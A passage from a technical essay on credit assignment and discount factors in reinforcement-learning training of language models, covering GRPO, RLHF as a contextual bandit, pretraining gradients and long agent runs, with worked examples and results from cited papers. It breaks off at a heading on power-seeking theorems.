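where G is the number of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Suppose the group has eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's number. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. Lambert notes that GRPO often uses many more answers per question than PPO does, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

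GRPO's credit horizon is therefore the whole episode, and the first token gets as much credit as the last. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that with a single final reward and γ = 1, GRPO distinguishes between answers but not between the tokens within one. If an answer succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, the filler around that step gets as much credit as the step itself. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move, so the actual updates can differ in size. *Self-Credit* (2026) points out that these differences don't reflect what each action contributed to the result.

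Most current language-model training has this property, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). It also applies to agents that work through many turns. *DRACO* (2026) notes that every decision in a long run gets identical credit unless the designers add a method for crediting steps or turns separately. *GRPO-λ* (2025) adds a form of GAE's weighting to GRPO and reports better results on mathematics problems. Some of its best results came from weights that emphasize early tokens more than GAE's usual weights do.

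### How the noise grows with length

Uniform credit still changes the model in the right direction on average. Filler appears in right and wrong answers alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel over many answers, while a helpful step appears more often in right answers and becomes more likely. However, it takes many answers for this difference to show. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the credit that a token receives into its own contribution and the sum of all other tokens' contributions. That sum is noise for the token in question, and it grows with the length of the answer.

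Suppose an answer consists of T independent choices, each of them good or bad with equal probability. A good choice adds 1 to the final reward and a bad one subtracts 1. Answers in which a particular choice is good then score 2 points higher on average than answers in which it is bad. The other T−1 choices also vary, and together they add noise with a standard deviation of √(T−1). Among N answers, half with the good choice and half with the bad one, the measured difference has a standard error of

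$$2\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{N}}.$$

N must be 4(T−1) for the true difference of 2 points to be twice the standard error. The table's last column gives the same calculation for the first choice in an answer when a perfect critic predicts the total and GAE uses λ = 0.95.

| Choices per answer | Noise from the other choices | Answers needed, same credit for all | Answers needed, perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
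| 10 | 3.0 | 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 396 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3,996 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 39,996 | 37 |

A pass-or-fail reward leads to the same growth. If an answer passes when its total is above zero, one good choice raises the chance of passing by about 8 percentage points with 100 choices, but by only 0.8 points with 10,000. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help because it scales the signal and the noise by the same factor.

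Real answers are easier to learn from than the example suggests. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain given the previous ones, so an answer of 10,000 tokens contains far fewer than 10,000 real choices. A model can also learn the same lesson from many different questions. However, the figure of 37 answers in the last column assumes a perfect critic, and no real critic is perfect. With a poor critic, training can do far worse than it does when every token gets the same credit, as happened with plain PPO on the AIME problems.

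## Human-feedback training treats a whole reply as one choice

In RLHF, the reward model provides the single score at the end of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, calls its training set-up a "bandit environment". The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes a reply, scores the whole reply and ends the episode. Because the prompt varies, this is called a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per situation and no later consequences.

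### Two descriptions of the same objective

In the bandit description, the prompt x is the situation and the whole reply y is the action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and InstructGPT's limit of 1,000 tokens per reply, the model chooses among roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible actions. It can't store a separate probability for each, so it builds the reply one token at a time. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

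The token-level description treats each of those steps as an action, and the episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches the length limit. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) explain in *DPO Meets PPO* that the transitions are deterministic, because writing a token just adds it to the text. The score R(x, y) arrives with the last token.

For a reply of T tokens, the return from the first token is γᵀ⁻¹R(x, y). At γ = 1 this equals R(x, y) whatever the length, so the expected return is

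$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

in both descriptions. The policy updates agree too. The logarithm of a product is a sum, which gives

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where y_{<t} is the part of the reply before token t and b is a baseline, such as the average score of other replies to the same prompt. Making a whole reply more probable therefore means giving all its tokens the same credit.

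The equivalence holds only if no new input arrives between tokens. If a user could interrupt halfway through, the reply would no longer be a single choice, because a model that adjusted the rest of its text to the interruption could do better than one whose full text was fixed in advance.

Two problems with the same objective can differ in how easy they are to learn. Zhong and colleagues argue that PPO, which was designed for problems with many steps, is poorly suited to training with one score per reply. Their alternative derives a reward for every token from a second model trained directly on the preference data. It beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat replies, and matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. The extra rewards fall within the reply, so they improve credit assignment without lengthening the episode.

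### Why γ below 1 causes trouble with preference scores

Discounting breaks the equivalence because replies differ in length. Suppose reply A has 20 tokens and a score of 1, while reply B has 100 tokens and a score of 2. At γ = 0.99, their discounted scores are 0.83 and 0.74, so the objective favours A. If the reward model scored both replies 3 points lower, the discounted scores would be −1.65 and −0.37, and the objective would favour B.

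A reward model trained on human comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score fits the data equally well. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, so that example answers written by their labelers averaged 0. Discounting would then reward the model for shortening replies that score above 0 and padding those that score below 0. Without discounting (γ = 1), the zero point doesn't affect which reply is best.

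### The penalty on every token

A model trained only to raise its score tends to find text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They call it the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In common open-source versions of PPO, the full reward for token t is

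$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If training makes each token of a 100-token reply twice as probable as it was at the start, the penalties add up to 0.02 × 100 × ln 2, or about 1.4 points.

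The token-level problem therefore has a reward at every step. But at γ = 1 the penalties sum to −β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which depends only on the reply as a whole. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to show that the token-level and whole-reply descriptions remain equivalent with the penalty included.

Algorithms differ in where they apply the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lambert explains that PPO subtracts it from each token's reward before computing advantages. RLOO, which has no critic, sums it over the reply and subtracts the total from the score. In both, an early token can lose credit because it led to text that drifted further. GRPO usually adds a separate term to the training loss for each token, which penalizes that token only for its own drift. Many developers of reasoning models have turned the penalty off.

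### The discount factors in use

Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount when they estimated advantages for InstructGPT. The γ = 27.8 in their paper is the weight on an additional pretraining loss, not a discount factor. Lambert writes that RLHF implementations usually set the discount factor to 1, which helps the algorithm treat all the tokens as parts of one action. Brown and colleagues, who used a modified copy of the widely used training library TRL, write that they "will only ever take γ=1" in this setting. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative that trains on pairs of replies without reinforcement learning, has no discount factor.

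One exception is *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues, 2022), which used γ = 0.95 as its standard setting, giving a discount horizon of 20 tokens. In one task, GPT-2, a small early language model, had to continue film reviews as positively as possible, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The researchers measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower when a reference language model assigns the text a higher probability. They trained GPT-2 with PPO and with NLPO, their own variant of PPO that rules out unlikely tokens.

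Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues used γ = 0.98, a horizon of 50 tokens, in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025). Their pipeline resembles RLHF, except that the preferences come from the model itself. The model writes ten answers to a question, a program ranks them by the model's confidence in the final result, and a reward model learns the ranking. They tested a two-billion-parameter model on two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and MultiArith.

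| Task and method | Measure | γ below 1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, PPO (0.95) | Sentiment, higher is better | 0.602 | 0.651 |
| Film reviews, PPO (0.95) | Perplexity, lower is better | 33.8 | 41.0 |
| Film reviews, NLPO (0.95) | Sentiment | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Film reviews, NLPO (0.95) | Perplexity | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K, PPO (0.98) | Accuracy, per cent | 88.14 | 87.13 |
| MultiArith, PPO (0.98) | Accuracy, per cent | 98.83 | 98.52 |

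On the film reviews, setting γ to 1 made the text much less natural and slightly more positive. Sifa and colleagues conclude that discounting is at least sometimes better for generating language. The KL penalty may explain this result. At γ = 0.95, a score 50 tokens away has 8 per cent of its full weight, while the penalty on the current token counts in full, so for early tokens discounting works much like a stronger penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept γ at 0.95, perplexity rose to 41.9, about as high as with γ = 1, and sentiment reached 0.838. However, their code also adjusted β during training, so these results can't cleanly separate the effect of discounting from that of the penalty.

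The arithmetic results are weaker evidence. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference of one percentage point amounts to about 13 answers and could easily be due to chance. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was also nearly the same at both settings, 12.54 points at γ = 0.98 and 12.49 at γ = 1.

### Where the horizon ends

The discount horizon is infinite at γ = 1, but the episode ends with the reply, just as the corridor robot's run ended when its operators stopped it after eight moves. InstructGPT's replies were limited to 1,000 tokens, so the total weight on present and future steps never exceeded 1,000.

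The next prompt doesn't depend on the reply either. In the standard setup Lambert describes, prompts come from a fixed dataset. InstructGPT's training run had 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up around eight times, whatever the model had written before. Suppose one reply solves a user's problem, and another solves half of it and hints at more tomorrow. The second might bring the user back in deployment, but training doesn't simulate return visits, so the hint helps only if the reward model scores the reply higher for it.

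Over several rounds of development, a model's replies can influence later training prompts. Some of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers using earlier versions of it, and those versions' replies may have affected what the customers asked next. But no update gave a reply credit for the score of a later reply, for its effect on the user's later life, or for its effect on how developers would train the model in future.

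An episode can be a single reply even when the training data contains whole conversations. Brown and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the model writes the final reply to an existing conversation. The earlier turns are part of the prompt, and the model gets no reward for what the user might say next.

### Raters who predict consequences

The people who compare replies can consider consequences long after the episode ends. Under the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluation, a harmless output should not cause physical, psychological or social harm, or damage to property or the environment. For difficult trade-offs, labelers had to consider which output was more likely to harm an end user in the real world. A labeler comparing two pieces of pension advice has to imagine how each would turn out over decades.

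A labeler's judgment about long-term consequences still enters training as part of one immediate score. If labelers prefer advice that they expect to work out well over thirty years, the model learns to write such advice, so its replies can take the distant future into account. But the reward depends on the labelers' prediction, whether or not it comes true. If they consistently overrate a confident but poor investment plan, the resulting losses don't affect the reward model unless someone collects new data about them.

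Ouyang and colleagues found such predictions difficult to make. Earlier in the project, they had asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that labelers can answer from the text alone, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

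### Scores for whole conversations

Developers can lengthen the episode by scoring a whole conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that the quality of a reply often depends on what follows. When a chatbot asks for more details instead of answering, a rater can't judge that choice without seeing the user's response and how the chatbot uses it. A car dealer's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a successful negotiation.

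In one multi-turn task, a language model plays a teacher and another plays a student. The student may learn best from discussion, lectures or practical work, and the teacher doesn't know which at the start. Training runs two conversations of about ten turns on the same topic, and a preference model judges which was the better lesson. A critic predicts this final judgment from each turn, so an early question about how the student likes to learn can receive credit for a better lesson later. The objective adds up the rewards and penalties without discounting.

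Lang and colleagues compared this method with two ways of training on single turns. In one, a judge saw two possible replies at the same point and chose between them by their expected effect on the whole conversation. In the other, the researchers continued the conversation from each reply and compared the finished conversations.

A separate model compared the three teachers, all trained with ordinary RLHF. It preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations 60 per cent of the time over the one trained on predicted effects, and 59 per cent over the one trained on continued conversations. The two single-turn teachers were nearly tied, at 51.5 per cent to 48.5, so judging replies by what followed them brought no clear benefit by itself. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates based on continued conversations go out of date as the teacher changes. They add that single-turn comparisons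 only rank replies that share a history, while whole-conversation comparisons also rank different paths through the lesson.

The advantage was larger for bigger models. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the whole-conversation RLHF teacher won 55 per cent of comparisons against the teacher trained on predicted effects when both had 770 million parameters, and 82 per cent when both had 3 billion. Another method, which trains the teacher to produce lessons preferred over its own current ones, won 72 per cent at the smaller size and more than 90 per cent at the larger. The students were language models, and the preferences also came from language models, so the results don't show how much human learners would gain.

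Scoring a whole conversation instead of a single reply adds tokens, and it also makes the transitions non-deterministic, because the student's responses come between the teacher's replies. The model can then earn reward by influencing what the student says. The horizon still ends with the conversation, so a lesson that the student forgets by the following week can score as well as one that the student remembers for years.

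### Pretraining has no return

In pretraining, the loss for a document of T tokens is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Next-token prediction has no discount factor because it has no return to discount. After each prediction, the model receives the document's real next token, whatever it predicted. Its outputs can't change the rest of the text, so training can't reward it for steering toward text that is easier to predict.

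Training can still teach the model to prepare for later tokens. When the model reads token s, it computes an internal state h_s that later positions can use. The gradient of the loss therefore includes terms of the form

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial\theta}\qquad\text{for } s<t-1,$$

which adjust the computation at position s to improve the prediction of a token further on. No factor of γ shrinks these terms with distance. They can reach back as far as the stretch of text that the model processes at once.

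In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much this matters by training models with such terms removed. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary models clearly computed information in advance. On natural text, the evidence mostly suggested a simpler explanation, that information useful for the next token is also useful for later ones, although preparation increased with model size.

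Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal state represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. This shows that a model can choose a word several tokens ahead and write toward it. Pretraining gradients could help build this skill without any reward for the finished line, but the finding can't show that pretraining alone produced it, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through later stages of training.

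## Outcome rewards over long reasoning and agent runs

In training for reasoning and agent work, an episode can grow from a single reply to a run of a hundred turns. The run usually gets one outcome reward at the end, with γ = 1, so the training objective's horizon is the length of the run.

### How long the runs are

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and gives typical output lengths for each kind of training. An RLHF reply and a worked answer to an easy arithmetic problem each have about 500 tokens. Answers to hard competition problems run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME.

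Agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

An agent run differs from a long answer in more than length. The responses the model receives can vary from one run to the next, as in the tutoring conversations. The model also sees only part of the environment. A coding agent, for example, sees only the project files it has opened.

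The effect of a discount factor on such a run depends on what the designers count as a step. In the software run of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, a γ of 0.95 per turn gives the final reward 0.95⁶³, or about 4 per cent, of its full weight at the first turn. A γ of 0.9999 per token is much closer to 1, but it gives the final reward only about two millionths of its full weight at the first token.

| γ | Step | Discount horizon | Weight of the final reward at the start |
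|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | turn | 20 turns | 4% |
| 0.99 | turn | 100 turns | 53% |
| 0.9999 | token | 10,000 tokens, or about 5 turns | 0.0002% |
| 0.999975 | token | 40,000 tokens, or about 20 turns | 4% |
| 1 | either | no discounting | 100% |

The token figures count every token in the run. If only the tokens the model writes count as steps, and not the tool results it reads, the same γ gives a horizon that covers more turns. Neither tokens nor turns measure time, since listing files may take a second and a long test may take an hour.

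### The whole run as one action

An action can be a single token, one complete model output, or everything the model writes during the run. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) compare these choices in *GEM*, which presents a library of training environments for language-model agents. They note that many projects that train agents with GRPO treat the whole run as one action, which makes the task a contextual bandit again.

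This works even though the environment keeps responding. If h_t is everything the model has seen before turn t, a_t its output and o_t the environment's response, the log-probability of a run τ is

$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)+\sum_t \log P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t).$$

The second sum contains only the environment's terms, which don't depend on the model's parameters θ, so its gradient is zero. Multiplying the remaining gradient by the outcome reward gives an unbiased gradient estimate at γ = 1. In practice, the training code leaves tool results out of the loss.

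Liu and colleagues point out that this choice fixes γ at 1 and so removes the incentive to finish quickly, since a success after 50 turns earns as much as one after 5. They add that some projects instead adjust the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient.

The step limit also affects what an agent can learn. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied it in TextWorld, a text adventure game, using quests whose shortest solution takes four steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 55 per cent of new games with a limit of 6 steps, 73 per cent with 8, 80 per cent with 12 and 88 per cent with 16. The untrained model also improved, from 5 to 17 per cent, so part of the gain came from having more steps during the test.

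On SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, a larger model trained with GRPO scored 3 per cent with a limit of 10 tool calls and 22 per cent with a limit of 40. The untrained model stayed at 3 or 4 per cent, so longer runs didn't help without training. The longer runs also had a limit of 6,000 tokens instead of 3,000, so either change could have contributed to the gain.

### Credit for single turns

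Giving every turn the same credit becomes cruder as runs get longer. In Zhang's example, an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, and the dozens of correct actions that follow receive the same penalty as the mistake. Several recent methods try to work out which turns helped.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use the fact that many agent tasks end with a set of automatic checks. The same checks can run after every turn. If Φ_t is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the turn earns

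$$r_t=c\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),$$

with c = 0.5. A turn that undoes earlier progress loses points, and a turn that only looks something up earns nothing. At γ = 1, the return from turn t to the end of a run of T turns is

$$G_t=R+c\,(\Phi_T-\Phi_{t-1}),$$

where R is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 otherwise. ProCredit subtracts the average of these returns over all turns in the group of runs. It then adds a GRPO-style comparison of whole runs, which counts final progress as well as success.

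In their example, the user wants an agent to move a wake-up alarm to six o'clock and switch off two other alarms, named Gym and Work. Run A reads the list of alarms and declares the task finished. Run B moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym but forgets Work. Run C does everything. Ordinary GRPO gives runs A and B the same negative advantage on every turn, because both failed. ProCredit gives these advantages:

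| Turn | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the list | −1.44 | −0.69 | 1.96 |
| Move the wake-up alarm | not done | −0.69 | 1.96 |
| Switch off Gym | not done | −0.85 | 1.80 |
| Switch off Work | not done | not done | 1.63 |
| Declare the task finished | −1.44 | −1.02 | 1.46 |

Training still discourages every turn in run B, but it discourages the useful turns less than the premature ending. Passing one of the three checks earns a reward of 0.17, so each turn that passes a check gets 0.17 more credit than the turn after it. Reading the list gets as much credit as moving the alarm because no check had been passed before either turn. A pointless query at the same point would get that credit too, so the method can't distinguish necessary preparation from delay.

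Ma and colleagues tested ProCredit on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web applications. They trained models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, three times each, and tested them on 168 others. ProCredit completed 71.5, 78.2 and 78.7 per cent of the tasks, respectively, compared with 66.3, 72.8 and 75.0 per cent for GRPO. Adding final progress only to the whole run's score gave 65.4, 74.8 and 76.4 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from giving credit at the turn where progress happened. ProCredit's advantage over other simple methods shrank as the models grew, and at 35 billion parameters RLOO reached 78.5 per cent with outcome rewards alone.

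When a task has no partial checks, credit has to come from comparing finished runs. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Back to the Definition* with GRAFT, a method that joins several runs of the same task into a graph. Each state is a point, each action is a link to the next state, and runs that reached the same state share a point. Final states have a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRAFT passes these values backward, setting each earlier state's value to γ times the average value of the states that followed it. An action's basic credit is the same one-step advantage as in the corridor, γV(s′) − V(s), because no reward arrives before the end.

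Suppose three runs begin in the same state. Two open the right file, after which one succeeds and the other makes a mistake and fails. The third opens the wrong file and fails. Without discounting, the state with the right file open has a value of 1/2 and the starting state has a value of 1/3. Opening the right file earns 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17, in both runs, including the one that fails later. The mistake earns −1/2, and opening the wrong file earns −1/3.

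The method depends on different runs reaching the same state. This happens often in small text worlds. For free text, GRAFT merges states whose descriptions are similar enough. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 97.4 per cent with GRAFT and 72.8 per cent with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 82.3 and 56.8 per cent. Yao and colleagues took the GRPO results from earlier papers, so differences between the training runs may account for some of the gap. They also describe HCAPO, another hindsight method, in which the language model reviews a finished run and refines the credit for each step.

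### What happens when γ changes

Once each turn has its own credit, designers have to choose a discount factor again. Ma and colleagues tested γ = 0.95 per turn against γ = 1 in ProCredit and in GiGPO, an earlier method that compares turns taken from the same state. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed.

| Model size | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
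|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

For ProCredit, removing the discount raised completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points. The 3-point gain, at the smallest size, is about as large as the variation between training runs. The other two gains are less likely to be due to chance, especially since GiGPO also improved at those sizes.

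Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". If a successful run has one extra turn that changes nothing, every reward after it arrives one turn later, so its weight at every earlier turn is multiplied by γ, a 5 per cent reduction at γ = 0.95. With that discount, the final reward keeps 70 per cent of its weight at the first turn of a run that succeeds after 8 turns. If the run takes 16 turns, it keeps 46 per cent, whether the extra turns were wasted or necessary.

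Discounting's penalty on longer runs has the most influence when every run in a group succeeds. Comparing whole runs then contributes zero, so only the credit for single turns remains. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit in 92 to 94 per cent of such groups. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, the shortest run ranked highest in only 5 to 16 per cent.

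The agents duly learned to take fewer turns, and their success rates fell. These are the results for the model with 9 billion parameters:

| Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Average turns, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0 | 16.4 | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Medium | 18.0 | 21.5 | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Hard | 24.1 | 31.2 | 9.8% | 19.4% |

Training with a discounted objective can trade some successes for speed, but that doesn't fully explain the lower success rate on hard tasks, because the agent trained with γ = 0.95 did worse on them even by a discounted standard. Weighting the success rates by 0.95 per turn, at the average run lengths, gives about 0.030 for that agent and 0.041 for the other agent. On easy tasks, the same rough calculation favours the agent trained with discounting, by 0.45 to 0.43. It may have learned to hurry on tasks where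 this did little harm, then done the same on tasks where hurrying led to more failures.

When the researchers discounted only the groups in which every run succeeded, performance fell by 4 to 5 points at the two larger model sizes. This was less than half of the full drop at 9 billion parameters and about a third of it at 35 billion. The rest of the drop appeared only when they also discounted groups that contained failures.

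Liu and colleagues found a case where discounting helped. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and needs at most six. With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns and moved toward binary search.

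Suppose the model earns one point for the right guess and has enough turns to try every number. At γ = 1, counting upward from 1 scores the same as binary search, because both always find the number. At γ = 0.9, a correct sixth guess earns 0.59 points and a correct twenty-fifth guess earns 0.08, so discounting favors binary search, which usually needs fewer guesses.

The two tasks differ in whether taking more turns leads to success more often. If an approach succeeds with probability p after T turns, its discounted value is pγ^(T−1). An approach that takes k more turns must succeed γ^(−k) times as often to have the same discounted value. For ten extra turns, that factor is 1.67 at γ = 0.95 and 1.11 at γ = 0.99. In the guessing game, the slower strategy succeeds no more often, so any discount favors the faster strategy, which is the better one. On AppWorld, many of the extra turns are needed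 to complete the task.

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on TextWorld with γ = 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping all other settings equal. It solved 78 per cent of new games with γ = 1 and 66 per cent with γ = 0.99. They applied γ to every token rather than every turn, so the lower value gave a horizon of only 100 tokens. With 100 test games, the difference in success rate is just under two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs, so the result is only weak evidence for γ = 1 on this task.

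Discounting can also determine how useful new information must be to justify gathering it. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) trained agents to try an action, note what they found and go back if it didn't help. Their method, EAPO, rewards exploration by comparing estimates of how useful the agent's notes are for finishing the task now and how useful they would be with the newly seen state added. It multiplies the second estimate by γ² because looking and returning take two steps. At γ = 0.9, the new information must make the notes 1.23 times as useful for exploring to be worthwhile. At γ = 0.5, it must make them four times as useful, and at γ = 1 any improvement is enough.

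On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in real phone apps, the agent took an average of 13 steps at γ = 0.5, 23 at 0.9 and 45 at 1. Hua and colleagues found that very low values suppressed useful exploration, while values near 1 led agents to collect redundant information that interfered with later decisions. They chose 0.9. Their result is consistent with the one from AppWorld because EAPO rewards exploration and uses γ to limit how much exploration is rewarded, while ProCredit has no exploration reward to limit.

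A discount factor close to 1 can still have a large effect if the training method rescales the credits. GRAFT uses γ = 0.99. Suppose a run idles for one turn, then takes the right action from the same state and succeeds. At γ = 1, the state is worth 1 before and after the idle turn, and both turns get zero credit. At γ = 0.99, the graph gives the state a value of 0.980, so idling gets −0.0098 and the right action gets +0.0098. GRAFT then divides these credits by their standard deviation in that state, which turns them into −1 and +1 and makes the small discount a strong signal against idling.

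This may partly explain why agents trained with GRAFT finished in fewer turns than those trained with GRPO. Yao and colleagues attribute the reduction to more accurate credit assignment, and both causes could contribute. You can't tell from γ alone how strongly a method pushes toward short runs.

### Discounting to make answers shorter

Some developers want discounting to penalize length. Long chains of reasoning take computing time and make users wait, and reinforcement learning tends to lengthen them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) uses discounting to apply a small penalty to every reasoning token.

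They start from a model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the probability of a right answer and L is the average length of the right answers, the discounted return for γ near 1 is approximately

$$J_\gamma\approx p\,\big[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

As γ approaches 1, the penalty for length becomes too small to outweigh any fixed difference in accuracy, so it only decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in a finite set of policies, those that stay optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1 have the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

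How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and one way of reasoning is right 70 per cent of the time using 1,000 tokens, while another is right 80 per cent of the time using 5,000. At γ = 0.9999, their expected discounted rewards are 0.63 and 0.49, so training favours the shorter, less accurate one. At γ = 0.99999, they are 0.69 and 0.76. The order changes at about γ = 0.99997. For any finite collection of problems, some value of γ is close enough to 1 for all of them, but that value depends on the most demanding problem, and developers don't know it in advance.

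Discounting also differs from a fixed penalty per token, which would lower the reward for every token of a failed attempt. With discounting, a wrong answer receives zero reward whatever its length, so the model has no incentive to cut short an attempt that is going to fail.

In training, Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reward for correctness and count only reasoning tokens, so the final answer and its formatting are exempt. GRPO treats the whole response as one action, but it can still use this scheme because the discount is included in the response's total score before GRPO compares it with other responses. Shorter correct responses then get more credit than longer ones.

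On GSM8K, MATH and other mathematics problems, discounted training produced substantially shorter answers and matched the accuracy of undiscounted training. The researchers let the discounted model produce more answers to make up for their shorter length, so both versions trained on a similar number of tokens. The results therefore don't show whether accuracy would match if both had the same number of attempts.

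### When success becomes rare

Longer runs give an agent more chances to fail. If each turn independently has a 99 per cent chance of going well and one bad turn ruins the task, a run of 64 turns succeeds 53 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per turn, it succeeds less than 4 per cent of the time. Real agents can often repair their mistakes, but a method that learns from comparing outcomes needs at least some runs to succeed.

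Wang and Ammanabrolu used GRPO with groups of four runs to train a model that initially scored 4 per cent on SWE-Gym. At that rate, about 85 per cent of groups contain no success, so a single reward for passing all the tests gives every run in those groups an advantage of zero. Training with that reward left the score at 4.2 per cent, while rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22 per cent.

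They also compared algorithms on two sizes of TextWorld game. The smaller had two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, and the larger had four rooms, six objects and an eight-step quest. The table gives success rates for the two models they trained.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, small game | 1.5 billion, large game | 7 billion, small game | 7 billion, large game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
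| No training | 15% | 1% | 65% | 28% |
| PPO | 88% | 59% | 98% | 72% |
| RLOO | 51% | 0% | 97% | 47% |
| GRPO | 18% | 2% | 79% | 36% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu report that RLOO and GRPO collapsed with the smaller model on the large game. PPO did better, and it has a critic that can assign credit before a run ends. But the large game had more rooms and objects as well as a longer quest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The untrained model almost never won the large game, which leaves little for a method without a critic to learn from.

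A critic isn't a reliable remedy either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PPO did best of four algorithms on long games of Sudoku but poorly on Minesweeper. They attribute the poor Minesweeper result to the difficulty of training an accurate critic.

Partial rewards make failed runs useful for training. When every run in a group failed, ProCredit could still use differences in progress between the runs in 55 per cent of groups at 4 billion parameters and 39 per cent at 9 billion.

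They can also change which behaviour is best. ProCredit always scores a successful run above a failed one, and Ma and colleagues prove that its whole-run score leaves the best policies unchanged if some policy can complete the task every time. Without such a policy, safe partial work can score higher on average than attempts to complete the task. Suppose one approach completes the task 10 per cent of the time and otherwise scores zero, while another never completes it but always passes two thirds of the checks. With c = 0.5, their average scores are 0.15 and 0.33, so training would favour the approach that never succeeds.

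## What the power-seeking theorems require of an agent's horizon

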